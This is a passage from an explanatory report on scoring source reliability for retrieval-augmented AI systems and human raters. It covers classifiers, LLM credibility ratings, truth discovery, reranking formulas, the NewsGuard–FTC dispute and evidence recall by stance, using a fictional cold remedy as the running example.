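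However, the formula doesn't distinguish endorsements from criticism. If a medical charity links to the compound K seller to warn people about it, the seller's trust score goes up.

Newer classifiers learn which patterns of links predict a site's reliability. Carragher, Williams and Carley (2024), in *Detection and Discovery of Misinformation Sources Using Attributed Webgraphs*, trained a neural network on links to and from news sites and on the statistics companies use to improve their search rankings. The network reached an F1 score of 0.96, out of a maximum of 1, on a dataset of political news sites. F1 combines the share of flagged sites that were unreliable with the share of unreliable sites that the classifier flagged.

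The gap between this result and the 65% from 2018 is a poor measure of progress because the tasks differ. Separating reliable political sites from unreliable ones is easier than sorting outlets into three levels, where the middle level causes much of the difficulty. The labels also come from human raters, so both figures measure how well software reproduces those raters' opinions, including any bias.

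### Scores from language models

A language model can rate an outlet from its name alone because its training data contains much discussion of well-known publishers. Yang and Menczer (2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models*. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two raters rank the outlets identically and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. The models agreed well with each other (0.79 on average) but only moderately with human experts (0.50).

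When several of these models agree on a rating, it is probably because they were trained on much of the same material, not because the rating is right. Yang and Menczer also found that the models' ratings favoured liberal outlets by default, and that telling a model to take the role of a partisan shifted its ratings towards that side. Larger models more often declined to rate an outlet they had too little information about, while smaller ones were more likely to give a wrong rating. All nine models are now old, and current ones may do better.

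Other systems ignore the publisher and use a language model to judge whether the content is credible. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) breaks each retrieved document into short statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Donald Duck, creation year, 1934". A language model scores each statement's credibility from 0 to 10, based on whether the subject and object are real and whether the relation between them is true. The system combines this score with one for how relevant the statement is to the question.

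To test the scores, Jiang and colleagues added three false documents written by a language model to the Wikipedia documents for each question. One said that the University of Oregon's agreement with Walt Disney concerned Mickey Mouse, when it actually concerned Donald Duck. The researchers used AUC, the area under the ROC curve, to measure how well the scores separated the false material from the rest. The curve plots the share of credible items that pass each possible cutoff against the share of non-credible items that pass.

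The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen credible item scores higher than a randomly chosen non-credible one, with ties counted as half. For example, if two credible documents score 9 and 6 and two non-credible ones score 7 and 2, the credible document scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, all except 6 and 7, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5.

With the model GLM-4-Flash as the evaluator, the AUC was 0.86 for whole documents and 0.67 for single statements. This means the evaluator ranked a pair of documents in the wrong order about one time in seven, and a pair of statements about one time in three. A document gives the evaluator more information to judge, since one suspicious detail can lower the score of the whole text.

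The labels may account for some of the gap. Jiang and colleagues compared statements from the false documents with statements from Wikipedia, and note that the false documents also contain correct statements. Each statement seems to have taken its label from its document. If so, the evaluator lost marks for rating those correct statements as credible, and its true score on single statements would be higher than 0.67.

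When false statements are rare, an evaluator with a moderate AUC gives a larger share of wrong warnings. For example, an evaluator with an AUC of 0.67 could have a cutoff that catches 60% of false statements and wrongly flags 35% of true ones. If 50 of 1,000 statements were false, it would flag 30 of them and about 333 true ones, so only 8% of its warnings would be correct.

But even weak scores helped the system answer questions. With one false document per question, a Llama model without any scoring gave the exact answer to 19.3% of HotpotQA questions. One version of ReliableRAG raised this to 40.3% with the evaluator's scores and to 53.4% with ideal scores, so scoring errors lowered the result by about 13 points. A stronger evaluator recovers some of that loss. In a simpler version of the system, replacing GLM-4-Flash with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B raised the share from 34.4% to 41.3%. This seven-point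 gain seems well worth having, although Jiang and colleagues call the differences between evaluators relatively small.

The harder limitation is that the evaluator is instructed to judge from its internal knowledge. This works for Donald Duck, but a model that has never read about compound K can't tell whether the compound shortens colds. A model that has read mostly the seller's marketing may give the false statement a high score. It could also give a true finding a low score because the finding contradicts what most people believed when the model was trained.

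### Trusting sources that agree

Truth discovery compares conflicting statements from many sources and estimates together which statements are probably true and which sources are probably reliable. It rates a source as more reliable when its statements seem likely to be true, and a statement as more likely to be true when reliable sources make it. The method needs neither expert ratings nor a model's memory. *Truth Discovery with Multiple Conflicting Information Providers on the Web* (Yin, Han and Yu, 2007) introduced an influential version called TruthFinder.

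A simplified version needs two equations. The belief in a statement *v* is the trust of the sources that make it, divided by the trust of all sources that answer the same question:

belief(*v*) = Σ trust(sources stating *v*) / Σ trust(sources answering the question)

The trust of a source *s* is the average belief in its statements:

trust(*s*) = average of belief(*v*) over all *v* that *s* states

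Suppose three websites describe one of the compound K trials. Site A reports that 40 patients dropped out and the dose was 50 mg. Site B also reports 40 dropouts but doesn't give the dose. Site C reports 4 dropouts and a dose of 500 mg. All three start with a trust of 1.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that 40 dropped out (A, B) | | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Belief that 4 dropped out (C) | | 0.33 | 0.25 |
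| Belief that the dose was 50 mg (A) | | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Belief that the dose was 500 mg (C) | | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Trust in A | 1 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Trust in B | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Trust in C | 1 | 0.42 | 0.33 |

In the first round, two of the three sites report that 40 patients dropped out, so belief in that figure is 0.67. The sites are tied on the dose, so belief in each answer is 0.50. Site A's trust becomes the average of 0.67 and 0.50, or 0.58, and site C's becomes the average of 0.33 and 0.50, or 0.42. In the second round, these trust values break the tie. Belief in site A's dose rises to 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.42), or 0.58, because site A agreed with another site about the number of dropouts.

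Site B gets the highest trust score although it makes the fewest claims. In this simple version, a site can get a high score by repeating only what everyone agrees on.

Copying is a more serious problem. Suppose sites D and E have copied both of site C's errors. Three sites now report that 4 patients dropped out, and three of the four that give a dose list it as 500 mg. After two rounds, trust in C, D and E is 0.80, while trust in A has fallen to 0.20 and trust in B to 0.26. Belief in the wrong dose is now 0.86. Each round makes the scores worse, because the agreement among C, D and E raises trust in all three and lowers trust in A and B.

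This failure arises because the basic TruthFinder formula assumes that sources make their mistakes independently. If three sources each have a trust of 0.6 and state the same thing, the formula multiplies their chances of being wrong and gets a belief of 1 − 0.4³, or about 0.94. But if two of them copied the third, there is only one independent source, and the belief should stay at 0.6.

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) proposed a way to detect copying between sources from their shared errors. Independent sources often give the same right answer because there is only one, but they seldom give the same wrong answer because there are many. Suppose each of two sources is wrong 20% of the time and there are ten equally likely wrong answers. If the sources are independent, they will both be right 64% of the time and give the same wrong answer 0.4% of the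 time. If one always copies the other, these figures become 80% and 20%. A shared wrong answer is therefore much stronger evidence of copying than a shared right answer, since it is 50 times as likely under copying as under independence, compared with 1.25 times for a right answer.

The method requires knowing which answers are wrong, which is also what it is supposed to find out. In the example with five sites, the algorithm would at first treat the copied errors as true and would not flag them as suspicious. Methods of this kind estimate copying, trust and truth together, and they need sources that overlap on many questions.

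The assumption of ten equally likely wrong answers also fits common misconceptions poorly. Many people can believe the same myth without copying it from a single page, so independent sites may share the error.

Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google applied the idea to the web in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015). They used 2.8 billion facts that software had extracted from web pages to estimate how trustworthy 119 million pages were. The scores had little relation to PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance based on links. Popular gossip sites, for instance, tended to have high PageRank despite being inaccurate. The method depends on pages stating simple facts that software can compare, such as someone's birthplace. Counting pages can't settle whether compound K works, because that depends on how to weigh ten trials.

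### Reputation from a track record

If someone eventually checks the answers, a source can earn its score from results. Lu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain*, built a system that retrieves documents from several independent owners and updates a running score for each. After the model answers a question, a user marks the answer right or wrong, or a program compares it with a known answer. If *f*(*d*) is the contribution that document *d* made to the answer, the reliability *R* of its source changes as follows:

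*R* ← *R* + *f*(*d*) if the answer was right

*R* ← *R* − *f*(*d*) if the answer was wrong

When there is no known answer, the system estimates a sentence's contribution by generating answers with and without it and measuring how much they differ. A document that had little influence therefore gets little credit or blame. If the answer wasn't grounded in the documents at all, the system leaves *R* unchanged and lowers a separate usefulness score.

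Lu and colleagues tested the system with six simulated sources. They made some sources less reliable than others by replacing correct answers in the documents with wrong ones. The system performed 10.7% better than a conventional one without the scores. The researchers keep the scores on a blockchain, a shared record that no single administrator can alter.

The published formula adds up results instead of averaging them, which favours sources that are used often. If every document contributes 0.1, a source behind 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones scores 2.0 and ranks above a source that was right all 15 times, which scores 1.5. Dividing by the number of uses would fix this. The formula also takes points from good documents when they are retrieved with a bad one that causes a wrong answer.

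A blockchain protects the record of the scores but doesn't verify the feedback behind them. If a misleading quotation persuades the user that compound K works, the user marks the answer correct and the source's reliability score rises. The next answer is more likely to draw on the same source. Track records are safest where someone learns the truth independently of the evidence shown, as with a weather forecast.

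### Where a source score misleads

Most websites have no expert rating. NewsGuard reports that it has rated 12,765, while the average automated advertising campaign runs on 44,000, according to the same filing. The ratings cover more of what people read than these numbers suggest, because large sites get most of the traffic. Coverage is worst for specialist questions. For example, the relevant pages about compound K are trial reports and a shop, and a company that rates news outlets may cover neither.

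New sites have no rating because nobody has looked at them yet. Track records and truth discovery also have little data to use until a site has made enough statements to check. Sites in other languages have a similar problem. A careful newspaper in Vietnamese may be missing from English Wikipedia's list because editors there have never argued about it, and a classifier trained on English articles may misread its style. A missing score gives no information about reliability, so a system that treats it as a low score will penalize new and foreign sites for being unfamiliar.

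One score for a whole site also hides differences between its pages. *Forbes* publishes articles by contributors alongside its own reporting, and most newspapers publish opinion columns and paid articles alongside theirs.

Scores can also become outdated. The Hairpin, a respected women's website, closed in 2018. *Wired* reported in 2024 that a new owner had bought the web address and filled it with AI-generated articles. Any rating from before the sale would have applied to the new articles until someone noticed. Recording the date of each rating and checking whether the site has changed owners since then would catch some of these cases.

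This problem is extreme in scientific journals. *The Lancet*, one of the world's leading medical journals, published Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism in 1998 and retracted it in 2010. The journal deserved a high score throughout, even though this paper didn't. A system can automatically check retraction databases, which list individual papers, but this check would have missed Wakefield's paper for the twelve years before its retraction, and it will miss any flawed paper that is never retracted.

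### Who may rate the sources

Low scores can cost publishers money, and publishers contest them. The best-documented dispute is between NewsGuard and US regulators. WTOP News' *A media-rating company says a Trump agency is threatening its livelihood* (2026) reports that NewsGuard gave the website of the conservative network Newsmax 20 points out of 100. A Newsmax spokesman said that NewsGuard's co-founder, Steven Brill, was a Democratic activist and donor who had started the company to deprive conservative media of advertising.

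NewsGuard replies that its criteria are public and apply to everyone. It points out that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC, and the conservative *Daily Caller* higher than the liberal *Daily Kos*. It also says that two advocacy groups, within months of each other, accused it of opposite biases, one against conservatives and the other in their favour. It adds that Consortium News, a left-leaning site, sued it over a low rating. A federal court dismissed that case in 2025, holding that the ratings were protected editorial opinion.

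None of this settles whether the ratings are biased. NewsGuard picked the pairs of outlets itself, both sides would probably also complain if the ratings were poor but unbiased, and a court can protect an opinion without finding it correct. Newsmax's argument is also inconclusive, because a founder's political donations don't show that a particular score is wrong.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, demanded NewsGuard's records on 20 May 2025. NewsGuard asked it to withdraw the demand, calling it retaliation for protected speech. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, refused in March 2026 in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*. He wrote that the FTC was investigating whether advertisers and ad agencies had illegally agreed to withhold advertising by using shared lists of unsuitable publishers. He added that NewsGuard was one of seventeen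 recipients of such demands and had not shown that the investigation changed anything NewsGuard published.

NewsGuard's evidence of retaliation included Ferguson's own statements. In November 2024, before he became chairman, he wrote that NewsGuard and another organization led "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. Ferguson says he was setting out his enforcement priorities, as officials often do.

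The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 26 September 2025 set a condition on the merger of two large advertising companies, Omnicom and Interpublic. It bars Omnicom from directing clients' advertising with lists or ratings based on political views, including "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting", or on journalistic standards set by a third party. An individual client can still ask for such a list. The agencies that choose where advertisements appear are important customers of NewsGuard, which calls the condition a blacklist aimed at its business.

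NewsGuard sued in February 2026. UPI reported that three more advertising companies, Dentsu, Publicis and WPP, accepted similar terms in April without admitting wrongdoing. The FTC then dropped its demand for records, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. NewsGuard argued that the settlements made its position worse, but the judge refused a preliminary injunction. NewsGuard's lawyer said this was because the company had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* (Perlman, 2026) reported that an appeals court questioned the company's lawyer about that harm on 6 October 2026.

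Media Matters, another target of the same investigation, had more success in court. The liberal group, which monitors conservative media, won an injunction against its FTC demand in August 2025. According to the summary in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (Chen and Moore, 2025), the judge found that the group would probably be able to show that the FTC had retaliated against it. The FTC appealed. The ruling doesn't decide NewsGuard's case, but it makes the charge of retaliation harder to dismiss.

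Both sides have a reasonable concern. If every large advertising agency follows one company's list, a mistaken score can cut off a publisher's income across the market, even if the mistake was honest. But if a regulator that dislikes a company's ratings can penalize its customers, any organization that rates sources has a reason to score outlets with friends in government leniently. The scores would then become less accurate without outsiders being able to tell.

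The orders bind advertising companies and not AI developers, but AI developers are also among NewsGuard's customers, and the concern about concentration applies to them too. If several developers buy the same scores, one error will affect all their systems, and agreement between those systems will look like independent confirmation.

One alternative is to ask the public. In *Fighting Misinformation on Social Media Using Crowdsourced Judgments of News Source Quality*, Pennycook and Rand (2019) asked nearly 2,000 Americans how much they trusted 60 news sites. When Democrats and Republicans had equal weight, the ratings correlated strongly with those of professional fact-checkers. A balanced panel is harder to accuse of partisanship, but participants tended to distrust sites they had never heard of, which would again count against small and new publishers.

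A blind test would address the accusation of bias more directly. Analysts with different politics could apply the same criteria to articles with the outlets' names removed, and a second group could rate the same articles with the names showing. If conservative outlets scored lower only when their names were showing, the difference between the two groups' scores would measure the bias.

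## Filtering, ranking and labelling evidence by source score

A system can use source scores, whether from journalists, a classifier or a track record, in three ways. It can filter out every source that scores below a threshold. It can rerank the search results so that reliable sources move up. Or it can leave the results as they are and show each score to the rater as a label.

Filtering by source score removes documents without showing the rater which ones. With labels, the rater sees every document and decides how to use it, and may ignore the labels. Reranking removes nothing, but it can hide a document almost as completely as a filter, because a rater who reads five results will never see the one ranked fortieth.

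### Combining similarity with reliability

A dense retriever already gives each document a similarity score for how closely it matches the query. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply that score by a reliability prior, a number the system assigns to a type of source before it looks at the document:

score = similarity × prior

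The priors were set by hand: 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government pages, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for reports by organizations, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user posts, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text.

Suppose a search about compound K returns the seller's page with a similarity of 0.90 and one of the null trials with a similarity of 0.70. Ranked by similarity alone, the seller's page comes first. If each similarity is multiplied by a source prior of 0.4 for the seller and 0.9 for the trial, the seller's page scores 0.36 and the trial scores 0.63, so the trial comes first. The seller would need a prior above 0.70 for its page to outrank the trial.

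The other common formula is a weighted sum. Garg, Raj and D (2025), in *Structured Relevance Assessment for Robust Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, use two weights that add up to 1, so a single number α sets the balance:

score = α × similarity + (1 − α) × reliability

The same two documents change places as α rises.

| Weight on similarity (α) | Seller's page | Null trial | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
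| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.84 | Trial |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.80 | Trial |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.74 | Seller |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Seller |

The scores are equal when α is 5/7, or about 0.71, so changing α from 0.7 to 0.75 changes which document the rater reads first. Nothing about compound K makes either weight better. A developer would have to tune α on questions with known answers, and the best value for medicine may be wrong for local news.

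The weighted sum can also rank an irrelevant source above a relevant one because the irrelevant source is more reliable. Multiplication mostly avoids this. For a question about compound K, a peer-reviewed paper on knee surgery might have a similarity of 0.10 and a reliability of 0.95, while a patient's blog post about the compound has 0.80 and 0.20. With equal weights, the paper scores 0.525 and the blog post 0.50, whereas multiplication gives them 0.095 and 0.16.

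Multiplying the similarity by the prior can easily give the prior too much influence. If the best candidates have similarities between 0.70 and 0.90, the highest similarity is about 1.3 times the lowest. The priors range from 0.30 to 0.95, a factor of more than 3, so the order of these candidates depends mostly on the type of source.

Neither formula corrects for cherry-picking, and a list of trusted journals doesn't either. All ten trials of compound K get the same prior, so reranking leaves them ordered by similarity. The misleading quotation may move up when the seller's pages drop in rank.

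### A test on 120 health documents

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested their formula on a collection of 120 health documents. Ten were decoys that made false or misleading medical claims and closely matched the topics of the test queries. For each of ten queries, the system took the 15 most similar documents, reranked them and returned the top five.

The share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72, or from an average of 2.4 documents to 3.6. The gain is large for one multiplication, but slightly odd, because a document counted as relevant if it was on topic, whatever its source. Reliability priors could help only because the on-topic documents in this collection tended to come from better sources than the off-topic ones. In a collection where the best match is often a blog, the same priors could lower precision.

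The formula barely helped against the decoys, which took 16 of the 50 places in the top fives without reranking and 14 with it. The number of decoys fell for four queries, stayed the same for four and rose from one to two for the other two. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon suggest that reranking sometimes pushed down genuine documents with low priors and let decoys take their places. They ran no significance test because ten queries are too few, and they describe the results as exploratory.

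Even this modest result depended on accurate source labels. Every decoy carried a correct label, either "AI-generated" or "user's post", so the system never had to work out the type of source itself. When the researchers gave decoys false labels from better categories, the formula was less effective at suppressing them.

A seller could exploit this with little effort. If it renames its website the Compound K Research Institute, and the system files the page as a report by an organization, the page's prior rises from 0.4 to 0.70. The page then scores 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63, the same as the null trial. Repeating the words of likely queries would raise the page's similarity slightly and put it ahead of the trial.

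On four of the ten queries, precision was 0.50 without priors, 0.55 with priors spread over a range of 0.25, and 0.80 with ranges of either 0.65 or 0.89. The benefit seems to depend on a wide range, but a wide range also increases the reward for a false label.

### When a filter removes the counter-evidence

A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would remove the seller's two passages about compound K and keep all ten trials, as long as the system recognizes every trial as peer-reviewed. Suppose instead that four of the six null trials exist only as preprints (papers posted online before peer review) on a site the system doesn't recognize. This is realistic because trials with null results are less likely to reach a journal.

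The filter removes those four trials along with the seller's page if unknown sources get Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's prior of 0.35. The rater then sees four favourable trials and two null ones, when there are actually four favourable and six null. Reranking does little better, because a preprint of a real trial with a similarity of 0.70 scores about 0.25, while the seller's page scores 0.36.

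Some of this damage comes from treating "unknown" as "bad". Garg and colleagues grade sources from A, highly reliable, to E, unreliable, and reserve F for those that nobody can judge. The distinction is sensible, but F must still be given a number in their formula. Their design also answers "Unknown" when no document scores above a threshold and the model isn't confident in its own knowledge. This protects against empty search results but not one-sided ones. In the compound K case, plenty of good documents pass the filter, and the rater gets no warning that most of the opposing ones have been removed.

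Distrusted sources are also right fairly often. Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020) examined plausible headlines from fake and hyperpartisan news sites and found that many were true, so a reader who judged them by publisher would reject true claims. The study was about people, but an automatic filter based on publisher would reject those claims too.

A score also doesn't reflect what the source has to gain. If the seller's website admitted that a trial of compound K had failed, the page would still get a prior of 0.4, even though it would be better evidence than most because the company has a strong reason to hide the failure.

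Developers can measure some of these losses before they use a filter. They can calculate evidence recall separately for support and opposition, with and without the filter, on questions whose relevant passages they already know. In the preprint example, recall for support stays at four out of four trials, while recall for opposition falls from six out of six to two out of six. A combined figure would fall from ten out of ten to six out of ten, without showing that all four lost trials were on the opposing side.

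### A trusted list on the open web

On the web, a system has to choose among millions of pages that have no trustworthy labels. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) tested a question-answering service at the University of Iceland before its launch. The service answers questions about the European Union, and Iceland was about to vote on whether to resume membership talks. Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 articles that the service's editors had approved and once by searching the web.

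The approved collection is an extreme filter, since it excludes all other sources. It answered the question in 48.5% of the reviews, compared with 91.5% for web search. Of the 179 questions for which reviewers had checked both answers, 82 were answered only by web search and 8 only by the collection.

Part of that gap came from the age of the collection, not from filtering. Its articles dated from 2011 to 2013, so it couldn't cover recent events, and an up-to-date collection would have done better. Its failures were also fairly harmless, because 87% of the answers that missed the question stated openly that the material was insufficient. When the collection had an answer, reviewers thought 87% of the results were publishable with small edits, compared with 72% for web search, though the two groups contained different questions.

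Reviewers flagged at least one source in 35% of the web answers they read. Of the 110 flags on web pages, 87 were for untrustworthiness and the rest for irrelevance. The reviewers' comments most often objected to partisan outlets, opinion pieces, and second-hand reports where a primary source was available. The 6% figure for the approved collection isn't comparable with the 35%, because reviewers could flag its articles only for being out of date. The reviewers were five social science students who could see where each answer came from, so some flags may reflect a dislike of particular outlets.

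All of these web answers came from a model whose instructions already included a list of trusted websites. In a separate experiment, Einarsson and colleagues ran the same questions with and without the list. The list raised the share of citations to listed sites from 12% to 21%, so about four in five citations still went to unlisted sites. Those sites aren't necessarily bad, but the list had only weak control over what the model cited. A program that removes or reranks results before the model reads them would enforce the list far more reliably, but it would also reduce coverage, as a real filter does.

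The list came from a fact-checking site that follows the referendum debate. The model cited that site more than any other, and reviewers flagged about 10% of those citations, compared with 27% of citations to one broadcaster that openly opposes EU membership. The site's reputation was therefore somewhat informative, but its pages still needed to be checked individually.

Reading the answers more carefully would not have revealed the bad sources. Answers with a flagged source addressed the question about as well as the others, and reviewers found no significant difference in invented facts. Reviewers were less willing to publish them (47% compared with 81%), but they had just flagged the sources themselves, so this doesn't show that anyone could have spotted the bad source from the answer alone.

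### What labels do to readers

Labels avoid the losses of a filter because every document stays visible, but people may not use the labels. Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) ran the most realistic test, reported in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*. In mid-2020, they paid randomly chosen Americans to install NewsGuard's browser extension, which puts a green shield beside reliable news sites and a red one beside unreliable sites in search results and social media feeds. About 3,300 people completed both surveys, and 968 of them shared their browsing data.

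After about three weeks, the shields had no detectable effect on how much reliable or unreliable news people read. They didn't reduce belief in popular false claims about COVID-19 or the Black Lives Matter movement either. The study was large enough to rule out even fairly small average effects. In the last week, 80% of the group still had the extension running, so the lack of effect wasn't simply due to people removing it.

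One reason is that most people had little to correct, as more than 65% of those who shared their browsing data had visited no unreliable news site in the weeks before the experiment. Among the 10% with the worst news diets, the average reliability score of what they read rose by 5.4% while the shields were visible and by 8.6% in the two weeks after the free version stopped working. Aslett and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance and call it suggestive. The larger effect after the shields disappeared could mean that people had learned which sites to avoid, or it could be noise.

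Unlike these readers, raters are paid to make a judgment, don't choose what to read, and see the label right beside the evidence. Experiments that put labels next to particular news items are therefore a closer match to the raters' situation, and their results are mixed.

In one experiment, Dias and colleagues showed 562 Americans 24 headlines and found that emphasizing the publisher did not change the perceived accuracy of true or false ones. An explicit rating seems to work better. *Displaying News Source Trustworthiness Ratings Reduces Sharing Intentions for False News Posts* (Celadin, Capraro and colleagues, 2023) found that rating sources from one to five stars made people less willing to share false headlines and better at distinguishing them from true ones. Knight Foundation's *Assessing the effect of news source ratings on news content* found that a red rating lowered the perceived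 accuracy of articles among both Republicans and Democrats. The drop was sharpest when a political headline matched the reader's views, which is when a warning is most useful.

The difference could arise because a star rating gives people information they may not have, whereas the name of an obscure site means nothing to most of them. But the studies also measured different things. Willingness to share depends partly on reputation, and the social-media simulation in *Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment* was designed to rely on people's wish to avoid looking foolish. A rater who works alone and anonymously has no audience to worry about.

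Knight Foundation looked for an implied truth effect and found no evidence of one. In this effect, readers assume that unmarked sites are reliable because some unreliable sites carry a red mark. It would matter a great deal here because most websites have no score.

People may also overlook a label. Peacock, Masullo and Stroud (2022), in *The effect of news labels on perceived credibility*, found in two experiments that news labels attracted little attention and did not change how credible people found the story. A label that explained the type of story was easier to remember. If the same is true of source scores, "sells this product" would be a more useful label for the compound K website than "40/100".

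### When a good name replaces reading

A source label can also influence people's judgments too much. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* reports an experiment in which people gave statements an average truth rating of 3.49 with no source and 3.90 with a real, well-known news source. With an unfamiliar, invented source, the average was 3.43, which was not significantly different from the rating with no source, even though participants had rated the invented sources as much less trustworthy than the real ones.

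If raters behave the same way, showing the sources for compound K would make the cherry-picked quotation more convincing, because it comes from a respected journal, and would do little to make the seller's passage less convincing. A warning based on an explicit score might reduce trust in the seller's passage, but it would also make the quotation even more convincing, because the journal deserves its high score.

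Links to sources can have a similar effect. Clickable sources improved people's reliance in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, but Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Show me the evidence* that people clicked on at least one source only 22–28% of the time. They suspect that much of the benefit came from how credible the linked sources looked rather than from their content. Trusting reputable sources without reading them was safe in that experiment because the researchers had checked that every source was accurate, but it would be unsafe if someone had chosen a quotation to mislead.

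### Hiding the source from the rater

Warren and colleagues took the opposite approach and removed the source names to avoid bias for or against familiar outlets. They gave 208 people eight claims each, along with an AI system's verdict, its stated certainty and two documents that participants could open on the same page. Some participants also got a written explanation. The researchers told participants to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable. For each claim, participants decided whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

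The documents were one click away, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. Only three people opened none. Participants accepted the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. The study doesn't show how hiding the names affected these results, because no group saw them.

Many participants complained about the missing names, and some found the evidence hard to trust without them. They tried to judge a document's reliability by its format, language and, most often, use of statistics. One said they usually sided with the AI if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although nothing on the screen identified a source as respectable.

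So people still judge a source when it is hidden, using clues that are easy to fake. The compound K seller could write that "87% of users recovered within three days", and without the company's name, this might look more scientific than a trial that found no significant difference.

Menick and colleagues hid web addresses from GopherCite's raters for a different reason. They wanted raters to assess each quotation in isolation. When raters only have to decide whether the quoted words support the answer, a well-known address is a distraction. Sending people to search also carries some risk, as the title of *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* indicates.

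GopherCite did not filter out untrustworthy pages, yet the raters' instructions attributed every quotation to Wikipedia. One question asked where wild-caught sockeye salmon comes from. The system answered "the pristine, cold waters of the Pacific off the coast of Alaska" and quoted a page that praised "our sockeye salmon". Raters marked the answer plausible and supported. The location is accurate enough, but the adjectives are promotional, and a rater who believed the text came from an encyclopedia had less reason to question them.

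Showing the source's name can lead raters to rely on it instead of reading the quotation, while hiding it leaves them to guess about the source. A rating task could partly avoid these problems by asking two questions in order. The rater would first see the quotation without its source and decide whether it supports the claim. The interface would then lock that answer, reveal the source and its score, and ask whether the source is good enough for this claim. Einarsson and colleagues' reviewers made similar separate judgments, scoring each answer as a whole and flagging individual sources, but they could see the sources throughout.

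The second question would take extra time, but it would record two different faults separately in the training data. The seller's page would be labelled as supporting the claim but coming from a poor source, so a model could learn to look for a better source. The quotation from the favourable trial would pass both questions, because neither covers the sentence after it or the six trials that found no benefit.

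## Requiring an answer to cite every relevant passage

Under a coverage requirement, an answer must cite every relevant passage, so leaving out the six null trials of compound K counts as an error. To enforce the requirement, a developer must know which passages the answer should have cited, and for most questions nobody has a complete list. Much of the work on coverage is therefore about estimating what is missing.

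### Two meanings of recall

Researchers use "recall" for two different requirements on citations. The first is that every statement in the answer has a supporting citation. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that scores answers this way. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) defines ALCE's citation recall as the percentage of an answer's sentences that follow from the passages they cite. The second requirement, measured by evidence recall, is that the answer cites every relevant passage.

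Only evidence recall can detect an omission. If an answer consists of the sentence "Compound K shortens colds" and a link to one favourable trial, its citation recall is 100%, although it omits eleven of the twelve relevant passages. A short answer also has fewer sentences that can fail the citation recall test, so a model can raise its score by saying less.

Models still fairly often leave sentences uncited when they need a citation, at least on difficult material. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer questions about videos and cite the exact segments they relied on. On one dataset, Gemini 3 Pro answered 86% of the questions correctly but gave a citation for only 59.7% of the sentences that needed one. These percentages are rough because the human annotations cover only ten examples from each dataset.

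Requiring an answer to cite every relevant passage can also conflict with ALCE's citation precision, which is the percentage of citations that help support the sentence they are attached to. A trial that found no benefit doesn't support "Compound K shortens colds", so citing it for that sentence lowers the score. A model trained on this measure would learn to leave such trials out, unless it also wrote a sentence they support, such as "Six other trials found no benefit". Developers who want counter-evidence cited therefore have to require the answer to discuss it.

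### Recall by stance

Evidence recall can still hide cherry-picking if it is reported as a single number. Each answer in this table cites six of the twelve relevant passages about compound K.

| What the answer cites | All evidence | Supporting evidence | Opposing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four favourable trials and both seller pages | 6/12 | 6/6 | 0/6 |
| Two favourable trials, one seller page and three null trials | 6/12 | 3/6 | 3/6 |
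| Six null trials | 6/12 | 0/6 | 6/6 |

Evidence precision is 100% in every row, so the usual pair of scores can't distinguish the most one-sided answers from the balanced one. Reporting recall separately for each stance shows the difference. A developer who needs a single number for training could use the lower of the two recalls, which is zero for both one-sided answers.

High overall recall doesn't solve the problem either. If ten trials support a drug and one contradicts them, an answer can cite 91% of the trials and still omit the contradictory one.

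When there are no known opposing passages, recall of opposition is 0/0. A system should report this as "none known", because scoring it as 100% would suggest that someone had found the opposing evidence and the answer had covered it.

If evaluators count cited documents, the misleading quotation about compound K counts as covering its trial, even though it stops before the sentence about dropouts. Evaluators should instead require the finding together with its correction, so that quoting only one of them doesn't count.

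### Pooling the results of several searches

In a real collection, the total number of relevant passages is unknown. The traditional solution is pooling, in which several systems search the same collection, people judge the combined results, and the passages they mark relevant become the reference list.

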